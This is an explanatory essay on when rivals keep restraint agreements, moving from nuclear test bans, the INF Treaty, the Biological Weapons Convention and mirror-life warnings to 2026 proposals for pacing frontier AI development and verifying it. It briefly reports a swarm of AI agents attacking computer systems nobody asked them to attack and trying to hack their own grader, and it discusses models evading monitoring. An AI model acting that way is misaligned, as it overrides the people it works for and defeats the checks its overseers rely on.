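
In the models, rivals can hold back if each would notice cheating in time to respond, or if cheating would gain them little. Governments and scientists have tried restraint several times since the Second World War, with mixed results. Which game they were playing in each case is partly guesswork.

### The partial test ban

By the late 1950s, American, British and Soviet nuclear tests were spreading radioactive fallout around the world. The three powers stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a long series of tests it had prepared in secret. The United States answered with small underground tests within weeks, but took until April 1962 to resume testing in the atmosphere.

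The powers then tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered no more than three. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Each side could check compliance on its own, for example by sampling the air for fallout.

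After signing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States or the Soviet Union could have learned more about large weapons by testing in the atmosphere, but the other would have found out within days and could have done the same. Underground tests, which the treaty allowed, were also a good substitute, so neither side had much to gain by cheating. This made the game close to a stag hunt, and both sides largely kept to the treaty. It did much more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race, since both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China did not sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

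### When inspection is a threat

The failure to ban underground tests is an example of a wider problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because a state could prove its good faith by letting inspectors in. But a team that checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal.

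Some invented numbers illustrate their model. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Without a deal, state A attacks, which leaves A with 50 and B with 30, and destroys the other 20. Under a deal, B could secretly try to build a new weapon. Each attempt costs 1 and has a 20% chance of success by the next round, which would raise B's prospects from 30 to 80. If both states discount each later round by 10%, an attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 50 − 1, or 8, to B. If A finds out, B loses its share of what the deal had saved, which is at most 0.9 × 20, or 18. B therefore keeps to the deal only if the chance that A finds out is at least 8/18, or 44%. A always learns of a successful attempt, so it needs a 31% chance of detecting one that has not yet succeeded.

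If satellites and spies give A that chance, the states don't need inspectors. If not, B must let inspectors in. But what the inspectors see might raise A's prospects in a war from 50 to more than 61. A could then take everything for one round, worth 10, and attack in the next, for a total of about 65. B could expel the inspectors and start building, for a total of 35. The deal is worth only 100 in total, so it can't give both sides more than they would get by breaking it.

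Coe and Vaynman test the argument on negotiations from three periods.

| Negotiation | Could each side check without inspectors? | Danger from inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, because ships took years to build in the open | None needed | Treaties |
| Land and air forces, 1920s and 1930s | No, because reservists and civilian factories could quickly switch to war | High | No agreement |
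| US–Soviet missile freeze, 1964 | No | High | No agreement |
| US–Soviet missile limits (SALT I), 1972 | Yes, by satellite | None needed | Agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, because their launchers were mobile | High | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Low, after a change in the inspections | INF Treaty |
| Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, 1990–2003 | No | High | No deal, then war |

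Britain's Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might find some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". If they had, France might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

In Iraq, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also guarded him. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors' visits to that office and to the presidential palaces. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

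The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how rivals can sometimes check each other's compliance without exposing their most sensitive military secrets. Either superpower could have gained by secretly keeping banned missiles that could hit targets across Europe within minutes. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one missile plant, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without learning the design of permitted missiles.

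The superpowers had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The game resembled a stag hunt while inspections continued, but these ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. By then China, which had never been a party, had many missiles of this kind, so the two original parties had less to gain from joint restraint. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the treaties on Open Skies and on conventional forces in Europe as abandoned too. It also notes that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons.

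### Other reasons why arms control fails

Changes in inspection may not explain the contrasts in the table. Satellites improved between 1964 and 1972, but the Soviet Union also caught up in missiles, and a freeze in 1964 would have locked in its inferiority. Between the two rounds of the INF talks, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Coe and Vaynman themselves say that Soviet leaders came to see the army's objections to inspection as an attempt to hide waste and incompetence. A different leader might not have reached that view. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives more weight to changes of this kind. According to New Books Network, it argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can open the way to arms control.

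States may also want different things from a treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage together when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. That is true, but the rival still has to agree to the treaty, and may prefer an arms race to a treaty that puts it at a disadvantage.

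Detection deters only if somebody acts on it, which is a harder problem for their argument. The US think tank NIPP (2026) complains that the US government has been reluctant to call out violations for fear of harming the arms control process, and doubts that hostile states will give up weapons they consider vital to their aims. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that governments would even get as far as arguing about inspections. Cold War false alarms that raised fears of imminent nuclear attack do not seem to have made governments much more willing to negotiate.

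Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The conflict between transparency and security therefore arose in some very expensive rivalries, but the figure doesn't show how much of the spending that conflict caused.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that American research might teach poorer countries how to make them. The United States was therefore better off giving up the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, as in a harmony game.

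The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it included no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

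The Soviet Union therefore acted as if it preferred to have the weapons even when its rival did not, as in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. But its officials may have misjudged their rival. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had stopped. Someone who thinks the other side is cheating might cheat even in a stag hunt.

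Outsiders had little chance of establishing whether the Soviet Union was making biological weapons, because a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states face when they want to curb military competition without losing valuable civilian uses of the same technology. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and many foreign scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

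In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspections would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists held back more successfully in 1974, when they had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already put off an experiment with a virus that could cause tumours in animals. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments they considered most worrying, including giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics.

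A laboratory that ignored the letter could have gained a lead over its rivals, but it would have had trouble using that lead. Scientists get credit by publishing, and a paper would have shown colleagues, journals and funders that the laboratory had broken the pause. The pause was also short. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Their guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank.

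No known experiment broke the pause. The pause most resembled a stag hunt, because most scientists seem to have been willing to wait a few months if others waited too. The temptation to break safety rules grew once the work had obvious commercial value. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material.

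### Mirror life

Another group of scientists is now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They argued that immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria, and that viruses which attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them. They could not rule out deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Designers could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient absent from nature, but someone else could fairly easily remove that safeguard. Mirror antibiotics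 might protect some people, but not whole ecosystems.

The benefits look small by comparison. Mirror molecules may make long-lasting drugs, and mirror bacteria could help to produce them, but chemists can make the molecules in other ways. With so little to gain, even a very small chance of catastrophe is reason enough not to create the bacteria. Winning a race would also bring no obvious prize. A country whose rival had created mirror bacteria would gain little by making its own, and might add to the danger. For anyone who accepts the warning, the situation is close to a harmony game, in which each side does best to hold back, whatever its rival does.

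That may be why some researchers voluntarily gave up trying to create mirror life. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that the EU, the United States and China all funded projects on it, some as recently as 2019, but that no group is known to be trying to create it now. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of the warning's signatories had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it.

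Mirror life is still a weak test of restraint, because nobody can build a mirror organism yet. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (November 2026) says that scientists might manage it in the next 10 to 30 years. They may be tempted to build the components sooner. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, would be useful for making drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues want to stop anyone from making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would consider monitoring sales of some ingredients, but want no new limits on ordinary research into mirror molecules.

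As components get cheaper, more people will be able to try to make mirror life. *Mirror Life*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, therefore calls for agreed red lines and a global forum well before mirror life is possible. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations, and its chairs include the heads of the European Research Council and of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. The scientists behind the warning say in Think Global Health that their restraint is not enough. A single laboratory that didn't believe the warning could undo that restraint, as in the unilateralist's curse, and so could a terrorist who wanted to cause harm.

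Some people are dissatisfied with how the campaign began. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a meeting at the World Health Organization, notes that mainstream public agencies funded the early science, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk have been linked to the recent warnings. One participant asked how the rest of the world could hold the few capable countries to account. Two panellists cited the Montreal Protocol and the physics laboratory CERN as cases where countries kept cooperating because they shared the benefits.

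### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader can also offer benefits directly to a rival that agrees to hold back. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race between a leader and a laggard in which any discovery could be the breakthrough that ends the race. They had AI in mind and named the paper after the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side cheats, they go back to racing.

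The laggard gets tested technology without paying for the research, and the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new designs. But when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing, the bargain may work only if the gap between them is moderate, because a laggard close behind would rather try to win and a leader far ahead has little reason to share.

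In one example, the loser of the race loses 4 per round and the winner gains 1. Both sides accept the bargain when the gap between them is two discoveries. The laggard refuses when the gap is one, and the leader refuses when it is three or more. If the loser would lose only 1, the bargain fails at any gap, because the leader isn't worried enough to share. Higher stakes can therefore make the bargain possible, but it fails at any gap if ordinary discoveries are too valuable.

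A leader that pays the laggard money to stop racing keeps pulling ahead, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it falls too far behind. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard remains able to race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep the bargain. In some versions of the model, the bargain holds even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. Sharing technology could therefore avoid the trouble with inspections, but only where secret research would be too costly or risky to be worthwhile.

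The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is Stafford and Trager's main example. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected to a permanent divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and won a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build the bomb, but only nine have it. Many of the others loosely fit the model because they were close enough to building a bomb to worry the superpowers, but not so close that they would refuse a deal. Some also faced a stag hunt with a neighbour, since each could safely do without the bomb if inspectors confirmed that the other had none.

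The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed to helping countries that gave up the bomb, and sometimes helped countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still essential to getting the treaty accepted. Another explanation is that many countries relied on alliances with the United States or the Soviet Union for protection.

Sharing civilian nuclear technology can also backfire. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. One of these studies also found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, but the countries that joined may have been those that wanted the bomb least.

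### Successes and failures that go uncounted

Any list of successful agreements may overstate how much treaties restrain rivals, because countries most readily give up what they do not want. In 1971, for example, the superpowers signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons from the seabed, where neither had much interest in putting them. If rivals sign treaties banning ten technologies, keep the eight that ban things neither side wants, and break the other two, their compliance rate is 80%, even though the treaties restrained nobody.

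Failed attempts are easier to overlook because they often leave no treaty behind. In November 2026 a UN conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Other failures can look like successes at the time, as the Biological Weapons Convention might have in 1985. Some successes may also be unknown because a scientist dropped a dangerous idea without telling anyone.

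These cases cannot show how often restraint works, but they do show that hostile states can keep an agreement for years when each can see what the other is doing. The most useful comparisons are between technologies that the same rivals had at the same time. Between the wars, the great powers limited warships, which were easy to count, but not aircraft. In 1963 the superpowers banned only the nuclear tests they could detect. The 1963 comparison is imperfect, because the banned tests included those in the air, which also spread the most fallout and alarmed the public.

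None of these agreements involved a leading power giving up a technology it expected to be decisive. The United States came closest in 1946, when it offered to surrender its nuclear weapons to international control under the Baruch Plan. The plan let it keep them until inspections were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

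## Can AI developers and states agree to slow down?

In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began to discuss slowing a technology that they and their governments expect to be decisive. They called this "pacing", which means slowing development, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. By early December, Anthropic had begun to let in outside evaluators, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had published data that rivals could use. But no two companies had announced a shared limit, and the available measurements showed progress speeding up.

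### The calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about AI that can do AI research. They saw a real risk that such AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. Signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

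The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown but did not yet call for one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes their argument as saying that no company or country can slow down alone. The signatories more carefully wrote that each is under "intense competitive pressure" not to. A company under pressure can still slow down, but it has to expect its rivals to use the time to advance.

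In September, Amodei called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

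The plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

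The other companies responded within a day. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI rules and standards were "not at a place" to continue. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that Google's leaders agreed too. The Google researcher Stephanie Chan, in a comment on the July statement, had already named Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who publicly supported being able to slow down.

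Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough to make both slow down, though, their situation is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

A company's public support for a slowdown cannot show whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Even a company that plans to race gains if its rivals slow down, so it has a reason to praise restraint whatever it intends to do. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence than statements.

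### What the companies have committed to

Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Neither step limits how fast a company can develop AI, and investors may value a company less if it accepts such a limit. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the September calls, while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

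On 29 September, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala writes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

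### Has anyone slowed down?

The best public evidence comes from OpenAI. AI models begin their training by learning to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Researchers then measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a passage of N tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model works with), the pretraining loss is

−(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token),

where p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. A loss of 0.7 means that the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

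*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives this figure for OpenAI's models since 2022. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing it would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), saying he was "responding in kind". This was reciprocity on a small scale, in which one company took a modest risk and its main rival matched it.

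The data show no slowdown in AI progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, so a drop of 0.02 that used to take 11 months now takes about seven weeks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

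These figures are a poor test of whether the calls for restraint had any effect. Companies may have started work long before September on models they released in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's test also used little text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of its curve is partly an artefact. But no leading company has published evidence that it has slowed down.

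### Where would the limit be?

Companies that agree to slow down need a shared measure of when to stop. Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a successor to the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear when the loss is between about 0.70 and 0.68 on OpenAI's scale. Altman hoped the field could agree on such limits.

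Companies' published loss figures are not directly comparable, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.70 per token. If the other divides it into 1,250, its loss is 0.56. A rule that halted training once loss fell to 0.68 per token would stop the second company and let the first continue. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Measuring the loss per character on a shared test would remove this distortion.

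The larger difficulty is that pretraining is only part of training. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a model practises tasks and gets feedback on its results. This can greatly improve the model without changing its pretraining loss. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the figures from Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on a combined capability score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
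|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress over that period.

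Kaplan also warns that companies could game the limit by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a limit on loss would be better than none, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

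Even a company that kept to the limit might take more risks elsewhere. Kaplan expects developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use the wait to find better training methods. They would jump ahead when the limit rose. The Soviet Union similarly used the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 to prepare new nuclear tests.

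Kaplan therefore wants to track not only loss but also how capable models are after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Several measures would make progress harder to hide, but companies would also have more to argue about when one measure passed its limit and another did not.

Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes too dangerous. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups usually avoided a disaster when they knew the threshold and failed when it was very uncertain. An agreed limit can give companies a clear rule and let them recognise when others cheat, but it cannot remove the uncertainty about the real threshold. A company that thinks the limit is too cautious will still be tempted to exceed it.

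### Checking models that nobody has released

Outsiders can test a model that is on sale, but a company can privately use a stronger one to speed up its research. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, firms could sustain pacing at moderate levels of danger only if hidden progress was detected soon enough. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at its recent rate, it could pass through the whole range from 0.70 to 0.68 between two inspections three months apart.

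Embedded evaluators could watch training as it happens. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests what they might track: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power among its uses. Anthropic published its current figures and expects them to change if companies coordinate on pacing. Those figures could therefore serve as a baseline for judging whether Anthropic had slowed down.

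An assessment at Anthropic in October 2026 shows both the promise and the difficulty of outside evaluation. The evaluation group METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it reported that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

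This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. An independent inspector such as METR can ease it, because a company can show METR things that it would never show a rival such as OpenAI. But OpenAI then has to trust METR's judgement without seeing the evidence, and METR has to be willing to report bad news about a company that gives it access.

### What happens to a company that cheats?

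If one company breaks an agreement, the others can retaliate by racing too, but that brings back the danger for all of them, including those that kept their word.

A government could instead fine a company that cheats. The fine would have to be very large, because a lead in AI may be worth a lot. If a company would gain $10 billion by secretly crossing a limit and has a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine must be more than $20 billion to deter it. A ban on releasing the model that broke the limit would remove most of its commercial value, but the company could still use the model to build the next one. To be effective, the penalty would also have to cover internal use, and evaluators would have to stay long enough to enforce it.

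No such penalty exists for breaking the White House accord. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

### Companies outside the agreement

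A group of leading companies can slow down together only as long as it can tolerate others catching up. Suppose the companies are eight months ahead and halve their speed while everyone else continues at full speed. The others gain half a month on them every month and catch up after 16 months. By then, the leaders are eight months behind where they would have been without the slowdown.

If the leaders stop completely, the others catch up after eight months, and the delay is again eight months. A lead of L months can give at most L months of delay, however sharply the leaders slow down, unless the others slow down too. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to work on safety. Companies in democratic countries could get that by themselves only if they had at least a year's lead or were willing to lose their lead.

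The calculation assumes that the outsiders do not depend on the leaders. If they make progress partly by copying the leaders' models, they will slow down when the leaders do. Restricting their access to advanced chips could also slow them. If such controls cut the outsiders' speed by a quarter in the example, the leaders could stay ahead for 32 months and gain 16 months of delay. Amodei accordingly wants the United States to seek to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls".

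Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Once it is released, its developer cannot recall it, and users can modify it without telling anybody. An agreement would therefore have to reach developers before they release such models, and those developers may be in countries that have not joined.

A plan that preserves an American lead looks less like shared restraint to China. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. China's government dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance.

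China's objection is partly about payoffs. China may prefer a race if joint restraint would leave it permanently behind, which would make the game a deadlock. Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which a leader shares older technology with a laggard that stops racing, would make restraint more attractive to China. Export controls make it less attractive, although they may give the United States something to trade.

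President Trump objects that slowing down would help China catch up. He told reporters that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes this will see little value in joint restraint and will probably expect China to reject it.

### Would a slowdown mainly protect the leaders?

The companies that propose to slow down have a lot to gain from a rule that keeps rivals behind them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed pacing it. Karpf agrees that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

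The form of a limit determines how much it would favour the leader. A common cap on capability would stop the leader first and let the other companies catch up, whereas a common cap on yearly improvement would keep the leader ahead. Pachocki's common limits are of the first kind, while Amodei has proposed limits on the rate of progress and says that pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Either kind could also burden newcomers with audit costs, unless the rules covered only the most capable models.

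Competition law is another obstacle. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

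The lawsuit raises a problem because a promise between rivals to improve their products more slowly resembles a cartel. Companies need assurance that their rivals will slow down too, but giving each other that assurance could get them into legal trouble. Companies have more leeway under US law if each adopts the same policy independently, but a policy that a company can freely abandon gives its rivals less assurance. A government could resolve this by setting the limit itself. In *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026), most antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

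### What would a slowdown cost?

Slower progress would delay benefits that Amodei thinks could include cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei argues that some delay is acceptable because researchers can now use the time well. A pause in 2023 made little sense to him because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

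Some people argue that pacing AI development would help it progress. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) writes, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A serious accident could delay AI for much longer than a planned slowdown would. Suppose a slowdown delays progress by one year, and an accident would lead governments to halt development for ten. The slowdown then saves time on average if it lowers the chance of such an accident by more than 10 percentage points. Counting the harm from the accident itself would strengthen the case. But the argument depends on companies using the extra year well. If they only waited for the limit to rise, the slowdown would delay AI without reducing the risk of an accident.

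### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to slow it down. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its account of the meeting, China said both countries should keep AI under human control. A hotline could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which is useful even between rivals that keep racing.

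On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). These include some of the checks a slowdown would need, but the compact is still a proposal, and its announced subjects do not include a limit on the speed of AI development.

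By 4 December, members of the US Congress had proposed three major AI bills, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the pace of AI development, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies.

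The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if it had become law in December 2026, those measures would not have applied until about June 2028. Amodei's warning about a swarm that could take over the internet was for an earlier period, between March and September 2027.

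## Are more intelligent people more cooperative?

An agreement to hold back lasts only if the people behind it see that restraint will benefit them later and can resist a quick gain now. More intelligent people might be better at both. In experiments where people gain from cooperating in the long run, groups with higher intelligence test scores do cooperate more, mainly because they make fewer mistakes that reduce their payoffs. There is much less evidence that more intelligent people are more willing to cooperate when they would gain more by defecting.

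### Comparing universities

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test.

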